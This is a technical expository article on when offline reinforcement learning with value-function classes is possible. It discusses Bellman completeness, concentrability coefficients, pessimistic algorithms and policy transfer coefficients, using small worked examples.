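# When Offline Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Is Possible: Conditions on the Value-Function Class and the Data

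## The question and the definitions it needs

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program makes a sequence of decisions, each followed by a change in its situation and a reward, and tries to collect as much total reward as it can. Usually it learns by trying actions and observing what follows. In offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" in older papers), it must learn from a fixed set of records of some earlier way of acting and may not experiment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials, recommender systems and online education as settings that call for offline learning. In these settings the environment consists of people, who are hard to simulate accurately and whom a bad experimental decision can harm.

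When there are only a few possible situations, the program can treat each one separately and estimate by counting. Most problems of interest have far too many situations for that, and most of them never occur in the records. The program then picks its estimate of each action's long-run reward from a class of functions, such as all linear functions of some features or all neural networks of a certain shape. Whether this works depends on the class and the records together. Theorists have found many pairs of conditions under which it works, and many under which no method can work. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, tabulates nine combinations, of which four suffice and five do not. Nobody has found a condition that is both sufficient and necessary.

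### A decision process with two steps

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns to each state an action, or probabilities over actions. The process either stops after a fixed number of steps H, the horizon, or runs forever with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Discounting makes rewards beyond roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps nearly irrelevant, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the effective horizon.

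An example process with H = 2 starts in state s, where the program can go left or right, and neither action gives a reward. Left leads to state u with probability 0.8 and to state v with probability 0.2. Right always leads to v. In u, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. In v, left gives 0 and right gives 0.5. Then the process ends.

Let π be the policy that always goes left. Its value function Q^π gives, for each state and action, the expected total reward from taking that action and following π afterwards. So Q^π(s, left) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is also the expected return of π. Q^π(s, right) = 0, because π goes left in v after the first step. The optimal policy π* differs from π only in v, where it goes right. Its value function Q* has Q*(s, left) = 0.9 and Q*(s, right) = 0.5.

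The Bellman operator is the one-step calculation inside these sums. It takes any function f of states and actions, true or not, and returns the immediate reward plus the expected value of f at the next state. There are two versions. The operator T assumes the best next action according to f:

(T f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of f(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. The operator T^π assumes that π chooses the next action. Feed both with the true second-step rewards, and T gives 0.9 for left in s while T^π gives 0.8. Q* is the one function that T leaves unchanged, and Q^π the one that T^π leaves unchanged. This is why algorithms can look for value functions by hunting for functions that agree with their own Bellman update. With a discount, a factor γ goes in front of the expectation.

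The occupancy of a policy is the distribution of state-action pairs it visits at each step. At the second step, π visits (u, left) with probability 0.8 and (v, left) with probability 0.2. The discounted version is a weighted average of these distributions over all steps, with each weight γ times the previous one.

### The tasks and the data

The literature studies two tasks. In off-policy evaluation, the learner is given a policy and must estimate its expected return to within ε, for instance the 0.8 of "always left". In policy learning, the learner must produce a policy whose return is within ε of the best return, here 0.9. The tasks are closely related, since accurately evaluating every policy in a set would let one pick the best of them, but a hardness proof for one task does not automatically apply to the other.

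The records also come in several formats, which Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) compare in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The loosest format consists of separate transitions, each with a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The state-action pairs are drawn from a data distribution μ, which can be any distribution. In the example, μ could put 90% of its second-step records on u, although no policy gets there more than 80% of the time. It could even include states that no policy ever reaches. The second format, admissible data, rules this out by requiring that some behaviour policy have an occupancy equal to μ at every step. In the third format, the learner sees whole trajectories, which are complete runs of the behaviour policy.

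The pairs occur with the same frequencies in admissible data and in trajectories, but an admissible first-step record stops on arrival in u and isn't linked to what the behaviour policy did there. Trajectories can be cut into transitions, as Jia and colleagues note, but the transitions can't then be rejoined into trajectories. The definition of "admissible" also varies. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count mixtures of admissible distributions as admissible, and in their discounted setting an even mixture of the first two steps qualifies. It does not qualify under the definition of Jia and colleagues, which requires data from every step.

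### Conditions on the value class

The value class F is the set of functions from which the learner picks. Realizability means that F contains the true value function, but one has to specify which value function is meant. Evaluating the policy "always left" requires F to contain that policy's value function Q^π, which takes the values 0.8 and 0 at the first step. A class built to contain Q*, which takes the values 0.9 and 0.5 there, may well not contain Q^π. Some theorems assume that F contains Q^π for every policy π, which is a much stronger assumption than either of these.

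Bellman completeness requires the Bellman update of every function in F, not just Q*, to lie in F. (A common variant lets the updates lie in a second class G.) Suppose F contains only Q*. Then F is complete, since T maps Q* to itself. Now add a wrong guess about the second step, namely that every action in u and v has value 0.6. The update of this guess assigns 0.6 to both actions in s. Unless F also contains the pair (0.6, 0.6) for the first step, it is no longer complete, although it is still realizable because it contains Q*.

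Enlarging the class can easily destroy completeness, though it never destroys realizability. A richer class is the standard remedy for a poor fit in supervised learning, but here it may break the assumption on which the guarantee rests. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call completeness "much less desired" for this reason.

### Conditions on the data

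The usual measure of data quality is concentrability, the largest ratio between a policy's occupancy and the data distribution. Single-policy concentrability is this ratio for one policy, often the optimal one, while all-policy concentrability is the largest such ratio over all policies. Data have partial coverage if single-policy concentrability is small for a good policy, regardless of what the data miss elsewhere.

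Suppose the records come from a behaviour policy that goes left with probability 0.75 in s, 0.9 in u and 0.5 in v. It reaches u with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 and v with probability 0.4. The last column of the table gives the highest occupancy that any policy can achieve at a pair, divided by that pair's share of the data.

| Pair | Q^π | Q* | Occupancy of π* | Data μ | Ratio for π* | Worst ratio |
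|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, left | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| s, right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| u, left | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| u, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 13.3 |
| v, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 5 |
| v, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1 | 5 |

Single-policy concentrability for π* is therefore 1.48, and all-policy concentrability is 13.3. The large figure comes entirely from going right in u, which is a blunder. If the behaviour policy never went right in u, the figure for π* would fall slightly to 1.33, but the all-policy figure would become infinite.

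With few states, concentrability reflects how much data a learner needs. Jia and colleagues argue this for evaluation using two environments that differ only in the state where the ratio is largest. The reward there is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. If the target policy visits that state often enough to matter, the learner must tell the two environments apart, which it can do only by seeing a record from that state. In the example, someone evaluating a policy that goes right in u will wait about 17 second-step records (1/0.06) for the first relevant one.

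Concentrability depends on the environment as much as on the data, as Chen and Jiang stress. Consider a tree with H levels and two actions at each state, where every action leads to a different new state. For each of the 2^H leaves, some policy reaches it with certainty. For all-policy concentrability to hold with constant C, each leaf must therefore receive at least a 1/C share of the data. These shares can't sum to more than 1, so C is at least 2^H however the data are collected.

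### How many records are few enough

A learner that treats each state separately needs at least as many records as there are states that matter. This is infeasible when the states are camera images, since black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels already allow 2^10,000 states. F is meant to make the number of records needed depend on the complexity of F instead of the number of states.

Supervised learning shows why this is a reasonable hope. As Jiang and Xie recall, a fixed classifier's error rate on n labelled examples lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its true error rate with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing δ with δ/|F| makes the bound hold for all functions in a finite class F at once. The bound then depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, and it does not depend on the number of possible inputs. With δ = 0.05, going from one function to a million multiplies the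 number of examples needed for the same accuracy by less than five.

Foster and colleagues call an offline algorithm sample-efficient if it gets within ε of the optimum using a number of records polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ), the concentrability and log|F|. For infinite classes, another measure of capacity replaces log|F|, such as the pseudo-dimension. This is the largest number of points that can each be given a fixed threshold so that, for every pattern of above and below, some function in F matches the pattern. For linear functions of d features, the pseudo-dimension is d.

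As in supervised learning, one could try to evaluate a policy by averaging over trajectories. Because the data come from a behaviour policy rather than the target policy, one weights each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the behaviour policy, a technique called importance sampling. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difficulty with an environment that has one state and two actions. If the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin and the target policy always takes the same action, each matching step doubles the weight. After 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million agrees with the target policy, and its weight is about a million. Yet the problem is trivial, since a modest number of records is enough to estimate each action's reward. Value functions avoid the need for exponentially many trajectories by using the fact that they all pass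 through the same state, but this raises the question of which F is suitable.

### The open problem

The corresponding question in supervised learning has an answer. For classification with two labels, a class is learnable from a limited number of examples exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, threshold rules on a line, which label points "yes" if they are to the right of some point and "no" otherwise, have dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no". The criterion covers every class and depends only on the class, not on where the examples come from.

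Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making*, take this as their model. They observe that nothing similar exists for offline reinforcement learning and that an answer would have to involve the quality of the data as well as the function class. They combine the pseudo-dimension with a new measure of data quality, the policy transfer coefficients, and give upper and lower bounds that nearly match. But they say these results do not imply that either quantity is necessary for learnability. They leave open which necessary conditions on the value class and the data "fully characterize the statistical complexity" of offline decision-making with value functions.

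Supervised learning results do not transfer simply to the offline setting, for two reasons. First, the data follow one distribution, while success depends on another, the occupancy of the policy under study. Second, the data contain no labels giving the value Q*(s, a). Each record shows only one reward and one next state, so the learner must build its regression targets from its own earlier estimates. It is also far from certain that a single dimension could do for F what the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension does for classifiers, since some bandit problems have been proved to have no such dimension.

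The difficulty is specific to value functions. If the learner instead has a class of candidate environments, it is enough that the class includes the true one (realizability) and that the data has partial coverage. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) describes that case as almost completely characterised. But as Jia and colleagues point out, a class that can describe the full dynamics of a complicated environment is often too large to be useful.

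### What "necessary" can mean

"Necessity" has at least three meanings in the theorems said to prove it, and the meanings differ in who chooses the value-function class and the data.

Minimax necessity means that every algorithm does badly on at least one problem in a family of problems that share a parameter value, such as all problems with concentrability C. The lower bounds of Nguyen-Tang and Arora have this form. Their worst case is taken jointly over the environment, the behaviour policy, the comparator policy and the class F, so whoever proves the bound chooses F. Such a bound shows that no better guarantee can rest on the parameter alone, but it doesn't show whether a particular class given in advance is hard.

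Chen and Jiang "establish the necessity" of concentrability using the tree described above, where every leaf gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 except one, which does so with probability 1/2 + ε. Each choice of the good leaf defines a different environment, so |A| actions and H levels give |A|^H environments, and F consists of their optimal value functions. With two actions and 20 levels, log|F| is only about 14, yet the learner must find one slightly better leaf among more than a million. Realizability and completeness (with a second class G) both hold, and no choice of data distribution helps. A general guarantee therefore has to restrict concentrability or replace it with another condition. But a particular problem can have large concentrability and still be easy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the simplest example, a bandit (a problem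 with one state and one step) in which the data contain plenty of the good action and almost none of the bad one. The scarcity of the bad action makes all-policy concentrability enormous, but finding a good policy is easy.

Ideally, a condition would meet the stronger standard of pairwise necessity. A condition is pairwise necessary if, for every pair of a function class F and a data distribution μ that violates it, every algorithm fails in some environment compatible with that pair. Finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is necessary in this stronger sense, because every learner fails on every class of infinite dimension.

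All-policy concentrability fails this test badly. If the data from the two-step process never show what happens on going right in u, the concentrability coefficient is infinite. If F contains only the true Q* and a copy that assigns 0.3 instead of 0 to that state-action pair, the data are not enough to distinguish the two functions. But both assign 1 to going left in u, so they give the same optimal policy and the missing data do no harm. Concentrability does not reflect this because its definition does not involve F, and Chen and Jiang themselves suggested including F in it.

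The third meaning is that a single, completely specified problem is hard. Taken literally, this is never true, because for any one environment there is an algorithm that ignores the data and outputs the right policy. In the tree, the rule "always go to leaf 7" is perfect when leaf 7 is the good one. The hardness of a single problem only makes sense if the same algorithm must also succeed in similar environments. A theory of this kind would be more fine-grained than the one for classification, and solving the open problem does not require it.

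The question requires more than minimax necessity. Nguyen-Tang and Arora already had nearly matching minimax bounds when they wrote that necessity remained open, so pairwise necessity seems the natural reading. A statement of pairwise necessity must specify which environments the learner has to handle, because occupancies depend on the environment and a coverage condition is therefore not a property of F and μ alone. For every lower bound in the cases that follow, it matters which classes and data it holds for. A bound that holds for one specially built class is useful because it refutes a proposed guarantee, but it does not identify what is missing. Chen and Jiang made this point about their own conjecture that realizability is not enough. They noted that a proof would show that something beyond realizability is needed, "for which completeness is a candidate", but not that completeness is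 indispensable.

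## Value classes closed under the Bellman operator

Most positive results in offline reinforcement learning assume Bellman completeness. This assumption holds automatically when there are finitely many states and F contains every function of states and actions, because the Bellman update of any function in F is then also in F. Only the conditions on the data remain to be determined, so finite state spaces are the natural place to start.

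### Finite state spaces and pessimism

The smallest example, from *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), has one state and two actions. The first action has mean reward 1 and the second has mean reward 0, each with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The data contain N − 1 records of the first action and one of the second. A learner that picks the action with the higher average reward wrongly picks the second whenever its single recorded reward exceeds the first action's average. This happens about 16% of the time, and more records of the first action don't help. Yet the single-policy concentrability of the optimal policy, usually written C*, is N/(N − 1), close to its minimum of 1.

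Pessimism fixes this by subtracting a penalty from each action's average and picking the action with the highest result. The penalty shrinks like one over the square root of the action's number of records. If every average is within its penalty of the action's true value, each result is a lower bound on that value. The chosen action's lower bound is at least the best action's lower bound, which is at least the best action's true value minus 2b, where b is the best action's penalty. The loss is therefore at most 2b, however poorly the data cover the other actions. Since the best action has about N/C* records, the loss is of order √(C*/N).

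Pessimistic value iteration does the same over many steps. It estimates the transition probabilities P̂ by counting, starts from Q = 0, and repeats the update

Q(s, a) ← max{ r(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − b(s, a), 0 },

where the sum runs over next states s′. Finally it acts greedily on Q. The chain of inequalities from the one-state case carries over, except that the penalties now add up along the route of the optimal policy. If d* is the occupancy of π*, the loss is at most

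(2/(1 − γ)) Σ d*(s) b(s, π*(s)), summed over states.

The sample complexity follows from this sum. With rewards between 0 and 1, values range up to 1/(1 − γ), so a crude penalty is 1/(1 − γ) divided by the square root of the number of records at the pair, which is about Nμ(s, a). By the definition of C*, μ is at least d*/C* along the optimal route. The sum is then at most √(C*/N)/(1 − γ) times the sum of √d*(s), and over S states that last sum can't exceed √S. Solving for a loss of ε gives N of order S·C*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). A penalty based on the observed variance of the next state's value saves one factor of the horizon, and the final result is

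N ≈ S·C*/((1 − γ)³ε²), up to logarithms.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which built the framework around C*, had a fifth power of 1/(1 − γ), partly because its analysis used fresh records in every round. The formula doesn't include the number of actions, and the learner doesn't need to know C* or learn the environment. A full table of transition probabilities has about S²A entries for A actions, while the number of records needed grows only in proportion to S.

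No algorithm can do better in the worst case. Chen and colleagues prove this with environments that have S − 1 states with reward 1 per step and one further state with reward 4/7. In each of the S − 1 states, one of two actions keeps the process there slightly longer, and the learner has to find out which. Telling the two actions apart in a single state takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) records from that state. Together, the S − 1 states receive only a 1/C share of the records, where C is within a factor of two of C*. Multiplying the per-state count by S − 1 and by C gives the formula above. With fewer than a small constant times that many records, every algorithm misses the target with probability at least 1/4 in at least one of the environments.

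### Does C* have to be finite?

Matching bounds can suggest a stronger conclusion. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with proving that single-policy concentrability is "both necessary and sufficient for offline learning", and adds that no algorithm can guarantee improvement over the behaviour policy when C* is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that improvement is "impossible without further assumptions" when the coefficient is infinite.

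A small change to the two-step process from the first section refutes both statements. Let left in s lead to v with probability one in a million and to u otherwise. As before, right in s always leads to v, left in u gives a reward of 1, and the best action in v gives a reward of 0.5. The behaviour policy always goes left in s and chooses uniformly at random in u, and the dataset excludes the few records from v. Every policy reaches v with probability at least one in a million, so every policy has infinite concentrability, and switching to another comparator doesn't help.

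The pessimistic learner finds that going left in u gives a reward of 1, assigns a value of zero to the unrecorded action in s, and goes left twice. Its return is at least 0.999999, compared with 0.9999995 for the optimal policy and about 0.5 for the behaviour policy. It needs only a modest number of records, enough to determine which action is better in u. The general guarantee above covers this same algorithm, so its success here isn't due to having the right answer built in.

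The proof of the upper bound shows why. The sum of penalties weights each pair by how often π* visits it, and the penalty for a pair with no records is capped at roughly 1/(1 − γ). A missing pair with occupancy 10⁻⁶ therefore adds only about 2 × 10⁻⁶/(1 − γ)² to the loss. C* appears in the next step, which replaces the individual ratios with the largest one. Chen and colleagues also discuss a "clipped" coefficient, which replaces d* by 1/S wherever d* is larger. This lowers the ratio at states that π* visits often but doesn't change it at rare states, so the clipped coefficient is infinite here too.

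The lower bound establishes minimax necessity. No guarantee stated in terms of S, C* and the horizon alone can require fewer records, and no such guarantee can extend to C* = ∞, because no learner can do well on some problems with an infinite coefficient. If the probability of reaching v is again 0.2 and the records from v remain deleted, the data look the same in a twin environment where the two actions in v have swapped rewards. Every learner therefore loses at least 0.05 on average in one of the two environments. The unavoidable loss is roughly the probability of reaching the missing state times how much the choice of action matters there, but concentrability reflects only that the state is missing.

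The coefficient also mixes the quality of the data with information about which actions are best, because assuming a small C* partly means assuming that whoever produced the data already acted well. With one state, C* is one over the best action's share of the records. If C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the records, so a learner who knows this bound can pick the most frequent action without looking at the rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this rule's error falls exponentially in N, and that the pessimistic rule can't be optimal over the whole range of C* unless it is given the range.

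### Fitted Q-iteration

When there are too many states to count, the learner has to let F generalise between them. Fitted Q-iteration does so through a series of ordinary regressions:

1. Start with some function f₀ in F, usually zero.
2. For every record (s, a, r, s′), compute the target r + γ max over a′ of f₀(s′, a′).
3. Let f₁ be the function in F with the smallest mean squared distance from the targets.
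4. Repeat with f₁ in place of f₀, and so on for K rounds. Then act greedily on the result.

In the original two-step process (with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2), the first round fits the second-step rewards. In the second round, a record of taking left in s has target 1 if the next state was u and 0.5 if it was v. The best prediction is the average, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is Q*(s, left).

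In general, the best prediction in round k is the Bellman update T f_{k−1}, which the regression can find only if it lies in F. Since f_{k−1} depends on the data and could be almost any member of F, the analysis has to assume completeness, meaning that T f lies in F for every f in F.

### Adding a function can break completeness

Without completeness, fitted evaluation of a policy can diverge even with unlimited data, exact regression, and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true Q^π. Jiang and Xie attribute this result to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996).

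An example with two states, one action and no reward shows this. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself, so the true value is zero in both states. Let F consist of the functions that assign θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2, for any number θ. F contains the true value function, at θ = 0. Half of the records come from each state, so no policy's concentrability exceeds 2.

Both states lead to state 2, so every target equals 2γθ. The update would give both states the same value, but every function in F gives state 2 twice the value of state 1. The least-squares fit is θ′ = 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.9, each round multiplies θ by 1.08, so a starting value of 1 exceeds 2,000 after 100 rounds.

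The class containing only the zero function is complete, because the Bellman update of zero is zero, and the algorithm is trivially correct. Adding the other multiples of (1, 2) breaks both completeness and the algorithm. Adding more functions, until the two values can vary independently, restores both. These three classes are nested, so enlarging a class can either destroy or restore completeness. Enlarging a class can never reduce complexity measures such as log|F| or the pseudo-dimension, which is 0, 1 and 2 for the three classes.

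If the learner must succeed in every environment whose true value function lies in F, then an algorithm that succeeds for F also succeeds for every subset of F. The middle class above is therefore learnable from the same data as the largest one. Fitted Q-iteration failed with the middle class, but the learner can ignore the ratio of one to two and estimate both values separately. Since a subset of a complete class need not be complete, completeness can't mark the boundary between learnable and unlearnable classes.

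Completeness remains a useful sufficient condition, but the smallest complete class containing F may be far too rich. Jiang and Xie describe a case where the class grows only moderately. If the true environment is one of M known candidates, we can add to F the Bellman updates of all its members under each candidate, and repeat this about H times, where H is the effective horizon. Each round multiplies the size of the class by at most M + 1, so log|F| grows by at most about H log(M + 1). However, a learner with such a list of candidates has little need for value functions.

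Completeness can also come from the structure of the environment. In a linear Markov decision process, the reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of d known features of the current state and action. The Bellman update of any function is then linear in those features, so the linear class is complete with d parameters.

### From regression error to policy error

Given completeness, each regression in fitted Q-iteration is an ordinary supervised learning problem whose target function is in F. With high probability, its mean squared error under μ is at most of order V² log|F|/n, where V = 1/(1 − γ) bounds the values and n is the number of records. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) proved finite-sample bounds that use concentrability to turn this error into a bound on the policy's loss, and Chen and Jiang (2019) revisited the analysis.

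Let e_k = f_k − T f_{k−1} be the error of round k. The simplest choice is a policy π̂ that is greedy with respect to f_K at the first step, f_{K−1} at the second, and so on, as if the process ended after K steps.

The first part compares the estimate with the truth along two routes. At the starting state, the greedy value of f_K is at least the value f_K assigns to the action of π*. That value equals the reward, plus the discounted greedy value of f_{K−1} at the next state, plus e_K. Applying the same step to f_{K−1}, and so on to the end, shows that the estimate can fall below the optimal value only by the discounted sum of the errors that π* meets on its way. For π̂ the same calculation holds with equality, because π̂ takes exactly the actions that the greedy values assume. So the estimate exceeds the true value of π̂ by the discounted sum of the errors that π̂ meets. Adding the two gaps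 gives

loss ≤ Σ γ^t ( average of |e_{K−t}| along π* + average of |e_{K−t}| along π̂ ),

with t running from 0 to K − 1, plus a remainder of order γ^K for the rewards beyond step K.

The second part moves these averages onto the data. If a distribution ν is nowhere more than C times μ, then the mean of e² under ν is at most C times its mean under μ, since each term in the sum grows by a factor of at most C. An average of |e| is never larger than the root of the mean square. Each term in the loss is therefore at most √C times the regression error under μ, and the sum over steps contributes 1/(1 − γ). Altogether,

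loss ≲ (V/(1 − γ)) √(C log|F|/n).

The requirement that the data cover every policy comes entirely from the learned policy's route. In the original two-step process, suppose each regression has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 under the data. Single-policy concentrability for π* is 1.48, so the route of π* contributes at most 2 × √1.48 × 0.01, or about 0.024. The learned policy isn't known in advance, so the bound for its route has to use the all-policy figure of 13.3, which gives a contribution of at most about 0.073.

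A guarantee of this kind needs some limit on the coefficient, as Chen and Jiang's tree from the first section shows. Realizability and completeness both hold there, so the failure must come from the mismatch between μ and the policy's occupancy. The limit is again necessary in the minimax sense, because the class was built to contain one value function for every leaf.

### Pessimism over a set of functions

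The finite-state result needed coverage of π* alone, and ideally the same would hold for general classes. Penalising each state-action pair separately makes this difficult, because subtracting a penalty from a function in F usually gives a function outside F, and completeness constrains only the updates of functions in F. Jiang and Xie explain that analyses of this method often assume that the update of every function, inside F or not, lies in F. For linear classes, that assumption implies that the environment is a linear Markov decision process.

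*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism to whole functions instead. For each policy π in a set Π, the learner keeps the functions f in F that are close to their Bellman update T^π f on the data. It uses the lowest value these functions assign to π at the starting state as the lower bound for π, then picks the policy with the highest lower bound.

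The mean squared distance between a function and its targets includes noise in the targets as well as any disagreement between the function and its update. In the original two-step process, the policy "always left" has a true value of 0.8 at (s, left), but the targets in the records are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Their mean squared distance from 0.8 is 0.16, although the true value function agrees with its update perfectly. A wrong function that gives u and v the same value has no such noise in its targets, so the comparison unfairly favors it. Subtracting the smallest mean squared distance that any function in F achieves for the same targets corrects this. If F contains the update, the subtracted amount is just the noise, 0.16 in the example, and the difference is the true Bellman error. Completeness is therefore needed here too, though for a different purpose than in fitted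 Q-iteration.

The guarantee follows from an identity. For any function f, the error in the value it gives π at the start equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of f − T^π f over the occupancy of π. Let π be the comparator and f the function that sets its lower bound. Since f has a small Bellman error on the data, the lower bound is close to the truth if the data cover the comparator. The learned policy is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least the comparator's. So the loss relative to the comparator is at most of order

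(V/(1 − γ)) √(C log(|F||Π|)/n),

where C is now the concentrability of the comparator only. The route of the learned policy has dropped out, because overestimating that policy was the only danger on it and the lower bound rules this out. If the data miss π* altogether, the bound still holds for whichever good policy they do cover.

Weakening the assumption on the data requires a stronger assumption on the class. F must contain Q^π for every π in Π, and Xie and colleagues also assume that F is at least approximately closed under every T^π. Jiang and Xie show that closure is needed only for the comparator, since a valid lower bound is enough for the other policies. Even so, a class built just to contain Q* will usually fail these conditions. Finding the best policy also requires searching all of Π, which is rarely feasible, so Xie and colleagues add a practical version with a somewhat weaker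 guarantee.

### Coverage measured by Bellman errors

The proof uses concentrability only to carry Bellman errors of functions in F from one distribution to another. Xie and colleagues therefore replace it with exactly what the proof needs. For a distribution ν and a policy π, their coefficient is

max over f in F of E_ν[(f − T^π f)²] / E_μ[(f − T^π f)²].

It is at most the maximum ratio of ν to μ, and it can be much smaller because it depends only on differences between the distributions that can be detected using functions in F.

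In a simple one-step problem, the reward is proportional to a dose, and F contains all functions proportional to the dose. The data contain only dose 1, and the target policy gives dose 2. Concentrability is infinite because dose 2 never occurs in the data. But a function with the wrong slope is off by twice as much at dose 2 as at dose 1, so the coefficient, which is the ratio of squared errors, is 4. A learner using F can therefore extrapolate from dose 1 to dose 2, with its squared error growing by that factor.

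Averaging the Bellman error before squaring it makes the coefficient even smaller. Jiang and Xie use (E_ν[f − T^π f])² as the numerator, which is enough for estimating a return because the identity above involves only the average error. For a policy that gives doses 1 and 3 equally often, squaring first gives a coefficient of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while averaging first gives 2² = 4. With this numerator, the data only have to cover the policy's average feature vector when the class is linear.

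Both coefficients depend on F, as Chen and Jiang had suggested a coverage measure should. But both are infinite if F contains every function and the data omit the one-in-a-million state v. Some function in F then differs from its Bellman update only at v, so its error is zero under the data but not under the policy. The averaged coefficient does better when the data contain v but only rarely. With all functions allowed, it equals the mean square of the ratio ν/μ under the data. If v makes up one record in a trillion, the ratio there is a million, but v adds only (10⁻⁶)²/10⁻¹² = 1 to the coefficient.

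Xie and colleagues handle states that are missing from the data by not requiring full coverage. Their main theorem compares the comparator's occupancy with any distribution ν that the data cover, meaning that the Bellman-error ratio is at most C₂. The bound on the loss has two parts. The first is the familiar error of order (V/(1 − γ)) √(C₂ log(|F||Π|)/n). The second sums the occupancy that ν leaves out, weighting each state-action pair by how much the functions still consistent with the data differ there. A larger C₂ lets ν follow the comparator more closely, which shrinks the second part but increases the first. The bound holds for every C₂, so the learner gets the guarantee for the best value without having to choose it.

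In the modified two-step process, we can take the occupancy of the policy that goes left twice and move the millionth at v to u. The data cover the resulting distribution with C₂ of about 2, because the behaviour policy chooses each action in u with equal probability. The mass left out is one in a million, and the surviving functions can't differ by more than the range of possible values, so the second part of the bound is on the order of a millionth. The theorem's bound is therefore informative here, even though every coefficient above is infinite.

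The second part is also zero if the surviving functions agree on everything the data miss, however much that is. Coverage and the function class can therefore substitute for each other, which no ratio of distributions can express. But the bound is harder to use than a single number, because the disagreement depends on which functions survive, and that isn't known until the data are collected. The bound is also an upper bound for one algorithm under completeness, so it gives sufficient conditions without showing which are necessary. Nguyen-Tang and Arora use policy transfer coefficients to try to relax the ratio while keeping a description of the data that can be stated in advance.

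## Policy transfer coefficients as a measure of data quality

The guarantees for complete classes all use a single constant to convert a squared error on the data into an average error over the states and actions a policy visits. Nguyen-Tang and Arora instead let the conversion follow a power law. They develop the idea for contextual bandits, which are one-step decision problems in which a context x arrives at random, the learner picks an action a, and a reward between 0 and 1 follows. Since there is no next state, the Bellman update of every function is the true mean reward f*. Realizability and completeness are therefore the same condition, and the difficulty lies in the data and the size of F.

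### An exponent and a factor

Suppose a behaviour policy μ has collected n records. Let E_μ and E_π denote averages over contexts and over the actions of μ or of a target policy π. The pair (ρ, C) is a policy transfer coefficient from μ to π if every f in F satisfies

|E_π[f* − f]|^(2ρ) ≤ C · E_μ[(f* − f)²].

Regression on the data controls the right-hand side. The left-hand side contains the error in the estimated value of π when the learner uses f. Taking roots shows that if f has mean squared error e on the data, this error is at most (Ce)^(1/(2ρ)). With C = 1 and e = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01 for ρ = 1 but 0.1 for ρ = 2, so a smaller ρ is better. A valid pair (C, ρ) remains valid if ρ is increased, because value errors never exceed 1 and a larger exponent therefore cannot increase the left-hand side.

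The idea comes from classification. In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) study a learner who has labelled examples from a source distribution but wants to make few mistakes under a different target distribution. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus the best error rate in the learner's class of classifiers. They call ρ a transfer exponent if, for every classifier in the class, the target excess error raised to the power ρ is at most a constant times the source excess error. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets this to mean that n source examples are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target examples.

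This exponent depends on the class, unlike a density ratio. It also depends on the direction of transfer, unlike a distance between distributions. For example, data that thin out near a decision boundary are a poor source for a target that is uniform there, but transfer in the other direction works well.

Hanneke and Kpotufe's definition, applied directly to rewards, would put E_π[(f* − f)²]^ρ on the left. Nguyen-Tang and Arora square the average error instead of averaging the squared error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel, as they do in the value of a policy. The change can matter even without cancellation. If f* − f equals 1 with probability p under π and 0 otherwise, the mean square is p but the squared mean is p². For p = 0.01 and ρ = 1, this makes the factor C 100 times smaller.

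### How the older measures fit in

At ρ = 1, the smallest valid C is the largest ratio of (E_π[f* − f])² to E_μ[(f* − f)²] over F. This is the one-step case of the averaged Bellman-error ratio, which Jiang and Xie credit to Duan and colleagues (2020) and Song and colleagues (2022), so the new element is the exponent ρ.

Concentrability gives an upper bound on this C. If π takes no action more than κ times as often as μ does, then for any error function g

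(E_π[g])² ≤ E_π[g²] ≤ κ · E_μ[g²].

These two steps, which the analysis of fitted Q-iteration also used to relate regression errors to the data, make (1, κ) a valid pair. For linear classes, the same argument works with the relative condition number in place of κ, and again gives a valid pair with ρ = 1. The relative condition number is the largest ratio, over all weight vectors w, of the mean square of w·φ under π to its mean square under μ, where φ is the feature vector.

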